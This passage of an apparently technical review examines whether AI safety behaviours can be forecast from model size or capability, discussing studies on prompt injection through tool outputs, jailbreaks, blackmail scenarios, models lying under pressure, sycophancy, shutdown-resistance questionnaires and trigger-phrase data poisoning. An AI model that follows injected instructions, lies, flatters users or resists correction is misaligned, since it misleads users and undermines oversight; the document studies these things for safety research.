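The claim holds if δ_f is zero for every family and β is the same in all of them. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark scaling law for leaving out systematic differences between families, which could make its predictions less accurate.

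*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety. In one of its tests, an agent reads tool outputs that contain an attacker's instructions. Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.3 70B all score about 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but they resisted the attack in 92%, 94% and 31% of cases respectively. These figures count only valid outputs, whose share varied a good deal between models, but the gap is still very wide.

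They also compared 41 models from 12 developers on two other behaviours, avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios and refusing forbidden requests under jailbreak prompts. After they adjusted for capability, measured as the average of MMLU and GPQA, developers still differed substantially, with effect sizes of 0.34 for the scenarios and 0.57 for the jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the difference could be chance, since most developers contributed only a few models. A broader capability score might also account for part of it, as MMLU and GPQA don't measure skill at acting as an agent. But the gaps remained whichever developer they left out, so the assumption looks doubtful for both behaviours.

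A developer forecasting its own models can estimate δ_f from its small models and borrow only β from other families. This still requires capability to have the same effect in every family, but lets the families start at different levels. Wang and colleagues found that correlations between capability and safety within developers varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for the scenarios and +0.26 for the jailbreaks. These results are discouraging, though only six developers had enough models for the calculation.

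### Which safety benchmarks follow capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far safety benchmarks merely measure capability, which would let a developer present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They took the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks and correlated it with safety scores across 26 chat models. They also correlated the safety scores with training compute for the 21 models with an estimate. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour:

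| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to bypass refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
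| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

A strong correlation between capability and a safety benchmark, whether positive or negative, helps with forecasting, even when it makes the benchmark a poor measure of safety progress. Capability looks like a promising axis for dangerous knowledge and misconceptions, and a poor one for jailbreaks. For sycophancy, it was no better than compute. Even a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in rank unexplained, and differences between families may account for some of that. These correlations are also pooled, so they have the same weakness as a pooled slope.

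Later work suggests that such correlations depend on the particular benchmark rather than the safety concept. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

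How well a capability score correlates with safety behaviour can depend on how that behaviour is scored. Wang and colleagues had models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. MMLU's correlation with accuracy averaged over the two kinds of record was 0.71, but its correlation with accuracy on the safe records alone was only 0.16. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 across the first nine models they tested, before they expanded the sample to 20.

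### Honesty and accuracy

TruthfulQA tests whether a model has learned the correct answer, which is different from whether it states what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They then raised the same question in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing publicity for a company. They counted the model as lying if its statement contradicted its earlier answer.

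The researchers tested 30 models and examined the effect of scale in 27 of them, from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. Accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). They conclude that higher honesty probably comes from design decisions and fine-tuning, not pretraining alone.

Some of the fall may come from the scoring. Under this definition, a model can't lie on a question where it has no consistent belief, so its answer counts as honest. Suppose one model has consistent beliefs on half the questions and another on 90%, and each contradicts 40% of its beliefs. The first scores 80% for honesty and the second 64%, although they are equally prone to lie when they have a consistent belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues report that larger models do have more consistent beliefs. The result is therefore good evidence that scale doesn't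 make models more honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them less honest.

### Better plans or safer plans?

Robot planning shows in more detail how capability can raise a safety score. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave models planning tasks for robots, such as putting down a knife with a child nearby. The description mentions the child but doesn't warn that leaving the knife on the table is dangerous. A program then checks every plan against three measures:

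- Feasibility, F, is the share of plans that reach the goal.
- Safety, S, is the share that reach the goal without triggering a danger.
- Safety intention, SI, is the share that avoid danger when the program lets every action run, even if the plan would really have failed.

Across 18 open models from 3B to 671B parameters, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in size and safety by 12.0. The safety slope is 0.45 times the feasibility slope, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.55. Safety intention rose by only 4.5 points.

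Zhang, Qu and colleagues found that S is approximately F × SI. Safety intention averages 49% across the 18 models, so the ratio would be about 0.49 even if safety intention didn't change with size. The ratio therefore doesn't show that larger models become more careful at about half the rate at which they become more capable. Nearly all the improvement in safety comes from plans that work more often. The approximation is too high for Llama 3.1 405B, predicting that it will be safe on 27% of tasks when the actual figure is 22%.

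All these slopes pool several families and releases, but the published results for each model make it possible to calculate some within-family slopes:

| Models | Feasibility | Safety | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 open models | 26.8 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | 28.1 | 11.9 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 19.0 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B, 72B) | 23.8 | 11.1 | 13.5 |

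The pooled slopes happen to describe Llama 3.1 very well. If the developer of Qwen 2.5 had relied on them, it would have underestimated the rise in safety intention, which was three times as fast in that family as the pooled slope predicts. The Qwen 2.5 slope is a rough estimate, though, because it comes from two models.

Among the most capable models, planning ability is no longer a useful guide to safety. Five of the 23 models in the full study, which also included closed models, completed more than 90% of the tasks, but the share of their completed plans that were safe ranged from 48% to 81%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning turned on both completed more than 99% of the tasks, yet 81% of GPT-5's completed plans were safe, compared with 57% of DeepSeek's. A forecast based on planning ability alone would have given them the same safety rate.

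### How post-training can break the assumption

Post-training can change a behaviour while barely changing the scores that define capability. In the MASK study, adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12.2% without changing the model. Training that makes such behaviour the default could also raise the score. Ruan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using base models for many of their tests, but refusal and sycophancy matter mainly in post-trained models.

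The effect of post-training also depends on the benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models came close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but fell far short on instruction-following and hard mathematics. Default safety behaviour seems likely to resemble instruction-following more than knowledge.

Post-training can also confound a slope against capability, just as it can confound one against size. Let T be the amount of some kind of preference training and λ its effect on the logit of the failure rate at a given capability. A regression that leaves out T estimates

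β + λ Cov(S, T) / Var(S)

instead of β, taking S as a single score. Suppose capability lowers the logit by 0.4 per unit, preference training raises it by 0.3 per unit, and developers use one more unit of training for each unit of capability. The fitted slope is then −0.1, but a developer that keeps T fixed should expect −0.4.

Training on the test task is another confounder, because it can raise the capability score without adding much knowledge. The same problem could also affect the general ability that Hardy and colleagues inferred from leaderboard answers.

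### Capability lies between size and behaviour

It may seem safer to put both size and capability into a regression, so that capability serves as a control. But capability is a mediator, meaning that size affects behaviour partly by changing it. In a linear version with one capability score, where x is log size,

S = θx + ν and y = cx + bS + a.

When a developer scales its recipe, x changes and S changes with it, so the total effect of a tenfold increase is c + bθ. A regression that holds capability fixed is meant to estimate only c, the direct effect. The first equation of an observational scaling law assumes that c is zero.

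In the robot study, safe completions rose by 12 points per tenfold increase in size. For a model that completes half its tasks, the product rule implies that the increase would be only about 2 points if planning ability were held fixed. The 2-point figure is relevant to a researcher studying whether scale makes models better at avoiding danger, while an operator who wants to know how many tasks a larger model will complete safely needs the 12-point figure. Plans that work but cause danger, F − S, also rose, by 14.8 points per tenfold increase, because dangerous plans from weak models often fail before they do harm.

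Even the direct effect is hard to estimate. If a 7B model and a 70B model have equal capability, the 7B model probably had better data or longer training, so comparing the two also compares how they were trained. If the developers with the best data also do the most safety training, size will appear to make models less safe at a given capability. Comparing models only within families removes much of this bias, but capability and log size then rise almost together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When one accounts for 90% of the variation in the other, the standard error of the direct effect is about three times as large as it would be if they were unrelated.

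### When the capability axis is worth using

For closed models of unknown size, a capability score may be the only quantitative axis available. It also avoids the choice between counting a mixture-of-experts model's total or active parameters, and it reflects the gains from longer training. Using a capability score doesn't always require testing many models. In one comparison of prompting methods, Ruan and colleagues recovered the main trends with 12 well-chosen models instead of 47.

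For a developer that knows the sizes of its models, a capability axis is useful only if it makes families more alike. To check this, the analyst can estimate each family's slope per tenfold increase in compute and per unit of capability, then compare the heterogeneity on the two axes, each relative to its average slope. In the example of families P and Q, slopes of −0.8 and −0.4 against compute both become −0.4 against capability, so the heterogeneity disappears. If the slopes of real families vary just as much against capability, borrowing β from them is no better than borrowing their slopes against compute.

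## What do models trained on one recipe show?

Family intercepts, meta-analysis and capability scores are all meant to correct for differences between existing recipes. Researchers can avoid most of those differences by training the models themselves. In a controlled suite, they use the same recipe for every model except for the factors they choose to vary, so a trend with size can't be due to the developers of larger models having better data.

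Pythia is the most common suite in this literature. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained the suite's ten models, from 14M to 12B parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of English documents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs for each of the five smallest sizes, up to 410M, which differ from the original run only in their random seed. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) provides a third suite of 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, each trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations.

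One recipe doesn't mean identical settings. A learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that suits a small model can make a large one unstable. Held and colleagues therefore set it by a rule,

η ∝ √B / d,

where B is the number of sequences in each training batch and d is the width of the network. The rule stays the same while the learning rate changes with size.

The token budget is harder to hold constant, because researchers can reasonably define a constant budget in different ways. Pythia trains models of every size on the same number of tokens. Others use about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the best ratio for a given amount of compute. Held and colleagues tried several combinations of model size and token count at each compute budget and kept the best one. A model with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute to train in Pythia, but a hundred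 times at 20 tokens per parameter, which halves any slope measured against compute. A suite that also scales data is more useful to a developer that plans to train its next model on more data.

### How much of a trend could be luck?

The seed determines a model's initial parameters and which documents appear together in a training batch. In PolyPythias, accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied little between seeds, except in two 410M runs. The training loss suddenly jumped in both, and they ended up clearly worse than the other eight runs of that size.

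Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. The seed apparently affects which questions a model gets wrong more than how many. A safety researcher can therefore put more trust in a failure rate from one training run than in a list of the prompts that caused the failures.

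The exception was gender bias, where scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small, unreliable benchmarks, not real differences between the models. Many safety tests are also small, so measuring how their scores change with scale may require several seeds at each model size.

If a failure rate has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, the slope of a line fitted to one run at each of the five PolyPythias sizes has a standard error of 2.6 points per tenfold increase in size. Ten runs at each size reduce that to 0.8. One run at each of Pythia's ten sizes reduces it to 1.0, because those sizes cover 2.9 powers of ten in size instead of 1.5. These figures assume equal noise at every size, which can't be checked above 410M because Pythia has no repeat runs there. An unusual run distorts the slope most when it is at either end of the range. If the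 only 410M run were one of the outliers and failed 10 points more often than usual, the slope across the five sizes would rise by 5.7 points per tenfold increase.

### Does the trend survive a change of dataset?

Held and colleagues chose datasets with different origins. CommonPile contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC adds machine-written paraphrases to web text. All the models share the Qwen3 architecture. They assume that the error on any test falls as a power of compute F, so the ratio of the errors on two tests is also a power:

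E₁(F) / E₂(F) = γF^Δβ.

If Δβ is negative, the first test improves faster and the gap narrows. For example, the models trained on Nemotron-CC started with a loss of 3.16 on humanities questions and 2.45 on science and mathematics. A hundred times the compute reduced these losses to 1.61 and 1.56. The ratio between them fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which makes Δβ about −0.05. The gap also narrowed on the other two datasets, though the starting gaps differed.

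For varieties of English, the direction of the trend depended on the country and was again consistent across datasets. Relative to American English, performance on Canadian English improved by 0.3–0.5% per tenfold increase in compute, while performance on Nigerian English worsened by 0.3–0.8%. Scale can also have different effects depending on whether parameters or tokens grow. When the two were varied separately, extra parameters changed the gaps between countries, while extra tokens improved every variety about equally.

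The closest results to a safety behaviour use the questionnaires that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Held and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gave to the risky answer, such as one that objects to being shut down. Answers expressing a desire for influence, self-improvement or self-replication became more likely with compute on all three datasets. Two other groups of questions did not show that rise. These are their slopes, in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute:

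| Questions about | CommonPile | DCLM Baseline | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Resisting correction | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

The broad pattern held across datasets, but the size of the effect varied. For resisting correction, the slopes average −0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.19, some of which is sampling error. These models differ only in their training text. Models from separate developers also differ in architecture and post-training, so their slopes could easily vary more.

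All these effects are also tiny. Even the steepest slope in the table amounts to less than one point over the whole range of compute. The models had no post-training, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly 400,000 times as much compute as the largest run here. The results suggest only that small base models don't become more inclined to endorse scheming as they grow, and they aren't evidence that frontier models don't scheme.

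### Robustness with and without safety training

Howe and colleagues used Pythia to study resistance to attacks that add text to a model's input, a behaviour with more practical consequences. They compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B, which are a commercial family rather than a controlled suite. Alibaba hasn't published the token count for each size, but Howe and colleagues estimate that the 0.5B model saw 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones 10.5 trillion.

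They turned each base model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and fine-tuning it on 20,000 examples. They trained Pythia classifiers on six tasks: spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless one, checking a password and comparing the lengths of two words. They trained Qwen2.5 classifiers on the first four. Before any attack, the smallest Pythia classifier was right on at least 98.0% of spam examples and the largest on 99.0%, so differences in basic ability hardly matter on that task.

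Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not reliably so:

- On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7B model than against one with 124M parameters, a fiftyfold difference in size.
- On word length, size made no apparent difference.

In Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness, but it didn't help on spam and had no clear benefit on helpfulness. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with at least three seeds, but this doesn't account for chance variation in pretraining. If one Pythia size had an unlucky pretraining run, all the classifiers fine-tuned from it would be affected.

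The generation task gave a much cleaner trend. Howe and colleagues sent harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which have had safety training, and attacked only the requests that a model had initially refused. Each model resisted the attacks better than the next smaller one. If size had no effect, five models would fall into that order once in 120 times.

The comparison can't establish Howe and colleagues' view that safety training explains the difference, because the generation task also differs from the classification tasks in what the model has to do and how the researchers score it. Initial refusal rates ranged from 55.6% at 0.5B to 98.1% at 14B, so the attacks on different models started from different sets of requests. Alibaba may also have given its larger models better post-training.

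A second experiment gives the explanation some support. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked their classifiers and trained them on the results, a method called adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. They also resisted attacks better when the attack text appeared in a somewhat different position, though no size did so reliably when the text came at the very start.

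If larger models learn more from each safety example, the same safety training should make the size trend steeper. But Howe and colleagues also report that large and small models improved at similar rates, so the larger ones kept their initial advantage without extending it. That makes it less clear that safety training created the trend in Qwen2.5. Researchers could test this directly by giving base models of every size the same safety training, leaving copies without it, and comparing the size trends of the two groups on one task. For a developer, the robustness trend in classifiers without safety training is a poor substitute for the trend in models given the developer's own safety training.

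### Consistent mistakes and erratic ones

A model can fail by making the same mistake every time or by giving different answers on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure dominates as models grow. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Their main formula uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

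error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)].

Here y is the correct answer, f is the model's answer on one attempt, f̄ is a geometric average over attempts and E is the mean over attempts. The "error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistakes and 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although erratic errors have halved. Someone forecasting accidents therefore needs to know the variance itself as well as its share.

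Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. Across the Qwen3 sizes, error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 behaved similarly, but Llama 3 showed no such rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did. Using Qwen3 32B to sort the questions may have made a rise more likely, because the questions on which that model reasoned unusually long may also be ones on which it was unusually inconsistent. The smaller Qwen3 models were distilled, which may also have affected the trend with size.

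A more serious objection comes from *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). When every attempt produces a single choice, the geometric average almost coincides with the most common choice. Let p_m be the share of attempts that give the most common answer and p_c the share that give the correct one. For one question, error-incoherence is then approximately

(1 − p_m) / (1 − p_c).

A model that gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time scores 0.67. If it improves to 60% right, it scores 1, and it still scores 1 at 99% right. The measure can therefore rise because a model has become more accurate. Hägele and colleagues checked their results with a second measure, the Brier score, but with two options and a single choice per attempt, its error-incoherence equals the share of correct answers, so it also rises with accuracy.

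*An Investigation of Model Coherence* compared the smallest and largest models in each family. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models scored higher than the smallest on the original measure, but the largest model in every family scored lower on four alternative measures. The claim that larger models become more erratic therefore depends heavily on the measure, and these results are weak grounds for expecting a developer's next model to be more erratic.

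Hägele and colleagues also trained their own small suite of models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. This avoids both multiple-choice scoring and differences in recipe. Each model learned to imitate a simple algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl-shaped surface, writing out the numbers as text. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models finished closer to the target, but bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

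This is good evidence about the effect of size under one recipe, because nothing else important changed. But the models always produced their most probable output, so the same starting point always led to the same end point. Variance here therefore means scatter across starting points, not disagreement between repeated answers to one question. The task is also so simple that the result is more useful for illustrating what could happen than for predicting how language models will behave.

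### When data grows along with the model

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to teach it a hidden behaviour. Whether larger models are harder to poison depends on what else increases with model size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, counting variations in the amount of ordinary data and three seeds for each setting.

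The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model but only 0.00016% for the 13B model. The number of documents needed therefore stayed roughly constant as model size increased, while their share of the training tokens fell by a factor of about twenty.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. At the average length of the planted documents, that is about 7,000 documents for the 600M model and 155,000 for the 13B model, which makes large models look much harder to poison. Some of these experiments also trained every model size on the same number of tokens, as Pythia does. That design can test whether larger models learn more from each planted document, but not whether the extra ordinary data that larger models normally train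 on dilutes the attack.

Souly and colleagues tested dilution separately by training the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the attack remained about equally effective. They suggest that larger models may learn more readily from the planted documents, which would offset any small dilution. The flat trend therefore reflects both size and data, and a developer that increased only one could see a different slope.

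The trend also covers only whether the attack takes hold in pretraining. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden behaviour survives realistic safety training. In a separate experiment with Pythia 6.9B, further training on clean data gradually weakened a different planted behaviour. If post-training removed such behaviours more easily from small models than from large ones, the trend could rise with model size in finished models even though it is flat in base models.

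### How far one recipe reaches

The controlled suites are small and old by current standards. Pythia 12B and the 13B poisoning model were each trained with roughly 1/2,000 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The Pile dates from around 2020 and contains far less text about AI assistants than a recent web crawl would. On four of the harder tests in PolyPythias, every model up to 410M did no better than guessing, so those tests could not show a trend with size.

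Some findings about pretraining seem to carry over between recipes. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained models with three different architectures on the same text, using six seeds for each. From the 80th training step onwards, any two models' probabilities for words in ordinary sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93. They also found similar stages of learning in Pythia models from 14M to 12B. But these results are about predicting the next word. Models with the same training data can still make different choices, as shown by the modest agreement between PolyPythias seeds on multiple-choice questions.

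Pythia's lack of post-training is a bigger limitation for most safety behaviours. Pythia can provide a clean size trend for word prediction or for classifiers that researchers build from it, but not for sycophancy or refusal in a finished assistant, which depend heavily on post-training.

Even an almost perfect estimate of one suite's slope can be a poor guide to the slope of another developer's models. If slopes vary between recipes with a standard deviation of τ, the difference between two recipes' slopes has a standard deviation of √2 × τ, however many seeds and sizes each suite includes. In the earlier meta-analysis of five invented families, τ was about 0.21 logits, so the slope of a new family would typically differ from that of a perfectly measured suite by about 0.30 logits, which is larger in size than the average slope of −0.26.

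## What do checkpoints and successive releases show?

A developer that doubts whether another team's suite applies to its own models can look at its own records instead. It has checkpoints from each training run, and it has test results for every model it has released. People describe all of these as a model's development, but they vary different things:

| Series | What changes | What stays the same |
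|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one pretraining run | Tokens seen, learning rate, sometimes the data | Parameter count, architecture, tokenizer |
| Stages of post-training | The kind of training and its data | Parameter count, pretraining |
| Successive releases | Anything the developer chooses | The developer |

Among checkpoints, only those from pretraining come close to varying scale, because compute grows during the run. Their parameter count is constant, so at best they show the effect of more data. Post-training stages differ in training recipe, so comparing them can't show the effect of scale. Comparing successive releases could, but only if the developer changed nothing except size.

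### Why an unfinished large model is not a small one

The 12B Pythia model has used as much compute after 25 billion tokens as the 1B model has after its full 300 billion, by the 6ND formula. The two may still behave differently, because the 1B model has been trained on twelve times as much text (300 tokens per parameter, against about 2 for the 12B checkpoint). Its training is therefore much more likely to have included any given piece of rare text. If a behaviour depends on such text, the 12B checkpoint may lack it only because it hasn't been trained on enough data yet.

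The learning rate also differs. Developers usually lower it during a run, often along half a cosine wave that ends at a tenth of the peak. On that schedule, the learning rate is still at 98% of its peak one twelfth of the way through. A high learning rate keeps the parameters moving around, and the loss typically drops as the rate falls. The checkpoint will therefore usually predict text worse than a 12B model whose developer had planned to stop at 25 billion tokens. Researchers can correct for this by lowering the learning rate in a short extra run from each checkpoint. This allows a fairer comparison across token counts, but the number of parameters still doesn't vary.

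### A jump in the middle of pretraining

Developers often change the data during pretraining too, and this can matter more than the amount of training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophancy at 741 checkpoints on 30 open training paths, including those of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 family. They gave each model a short first-person story, such as one about baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asked whether the act was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, once each way, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their main measure is

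S = P(flip after disagreement) − P(flip after a neutral remark),

averaged over the two starting verdicts.

In OLMo 3 7B, S was 0.24 at the end of the first stage of pretraining. The next stage, mid-training, introduced data that included instructions, and S reached 0.59 within the first 2,000 of about 47,700 steps. The extra compute can hardly explain such an early jump, and an extrapolation from the first stage would not have predicted it.

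Roughly two fifths of the rise in S came from the model getting better at keeping an answer when nobody objected, rather than from a greater readiness to agree. Before mid-training, the model flipped after a neutral remark 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. The published figures imply that this fell to about 32%, while the flip rate after disagreement rose from about 70% to 91%.

Other open models developed differently, so one developer's pretraining curve is a poor guide to another's. K2-Horizon 3.7B was sycophantic at the earliest checkpoint tested and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints. In Apertus v1 8B, S stayed at or below 0.26 during pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations.

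### Which stage raises sycophancy?

After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests at each released stage of OLMo 3 7B and two other open models, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. These are the OLMo 3 results:

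| Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

On the advice test, the largest rise in sycophancy came from fine-tuning, while on the opinion test it came from reinforcement learning. On the rebuttal test, fine-tuning reduced sycophancy and the later stages restored some of it. Across all three models, preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role, noting that every fine-tuned model already had at least 85% of the released model's score.

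The 85% figure understates the importance of the later stages. It comes from the opinion test on OLMo 3, where a model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%. The fine-tuned model's agreement above that baseline was 68% of the released model's. The broader conclusion is better supported, since preference training was rarely the largest step on any test.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, however, found that preference training had a large effect in the same OLMo 3 7B checkpoints. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, such as telling the model to acknowledge its mistake. The flip rate rose from 12% after fine-tuning to 32% after preference training and then stayed steady. The two studies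 still disagree when their results are converted to logits, since this rise is 1.24 logits and the one in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test is 0.14.

The kind of pressure probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that argued for a particular wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and most of these rebuttals already swayed the fine-tuned model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that even base models move towards an answer that someone in the prompt endorses, and move further for a professor than for an unreliable source, but seldom change their answer after a bare objection. The stage at which a model becomes sycophantic therefore seems to depend on the kind of pressure.

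Blank and colleagues also traced the rise to an unexpected source. In nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3 32B had written the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The larger Qwen3 model flipped 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Blank and colleagues trained 15 new versions with different pairs of teacher models and found that the student's flip rate rose with

ln(s_C / s_R),

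where s_C and s_R are the flip rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. This ratio explained 76% of the variation. Training only on the original Qwen3 pairs produced a flip rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses cut it to 0.6%. Yet they found no examples in OLMo 3's preference data of a model caving in to a user.

Tülu 3's flip rate fell slightly during preference tuning, which used data from a mixed pool of models. When Blank and colleagues used the two Qwen3 teachers instead, the rate more than doubled. A developer could therefore release a much more sycophantic model of the same size just by picking different teachers.

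### Do the 7B and 32B models agree?

Huang and Cai also tested OLMo 3 32B. Both sizes come in an Instruct version and a Think version, which normally reasons at length before answering, although the test gave it no chance to do so. On a set of factual claims, the values of S were:

| | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 32B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Slope per tenfold increase in size | −0.02 | −0.30 | −0.47 |

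The two base models were about equally sycophantic. Post-training roughly doubled sycophancy at 7B but barely changed it at 32B, so nearly all of the decline with size appeared during post-training. A developer that had measured only its base models would have concluded that size made no difference.

Two sizes are weak evidence, and Huang and Cai warn that training data, objectives and duration change along with size. But they found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, which has four sizes from 1B to 32B. In that family, a model's own unprompted verdict influenced its final answer more in the larger released models, but not in the larger base models. The 56-model study of factual sycophancy also found a clearer benefit of size after instruction tuning.

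The 7B and 32B results are much more alike on when a model's particular weak spots form. Huang and Cai recorded how strongly pressure moved each model on each of 240 moral stories, then tried to predict the released model's pattern from earlier checkpoints. They first accounted for how the earlier checkpoint answered without pressure. At both sizes, predicting from the preference-trained checkpoint removed 91–93% of the remaining error, while predicting from the base model removed at most 9%. Predicting from a sibling version made from the same base removed no more than 23%. Two models can therefore have similar average sycophancy but give way to pressure on different questions, even if they share all their pretraining.

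This makes a late checkpoint useful for finding problems in the finished model. When stories are ranked by how sensitive a model was to pressure on them, the top fifth for Tülu 3 70B's preference-trained checkpoint overlapped by 90% with the top fifth for the released model. The overlap was 50% for a sibling model and would be 20% by chance.

### What a matching score can hide

Two checkpoints can also score the same at one stage of training and respond differently to the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a 1B OLMo 2 model after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six copies. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, varying only the kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text containing harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then had the same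 fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same preference training on general helpfulness data.

After fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and general ability. Preference training then reduced refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy but only 24.0 points in the safety copy. On the one of the three refusal tests with the largest drops, the web copy lost 51.9 points and the safety copy lost 35.7. The other four copies, which were trained on mathematics, educational text, filtered web pages or writing about values and AI conduct, had little or no protection against this loss.

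The safety text didn't give the same protection when Lu and colleagues put it earlier and followed it with web text. The advantage appeared again when they replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety, and it also appeared in Pythia 1B. They detected refusals by looking for set phrases, but a separate classifier agreed on 97–99% of responses.

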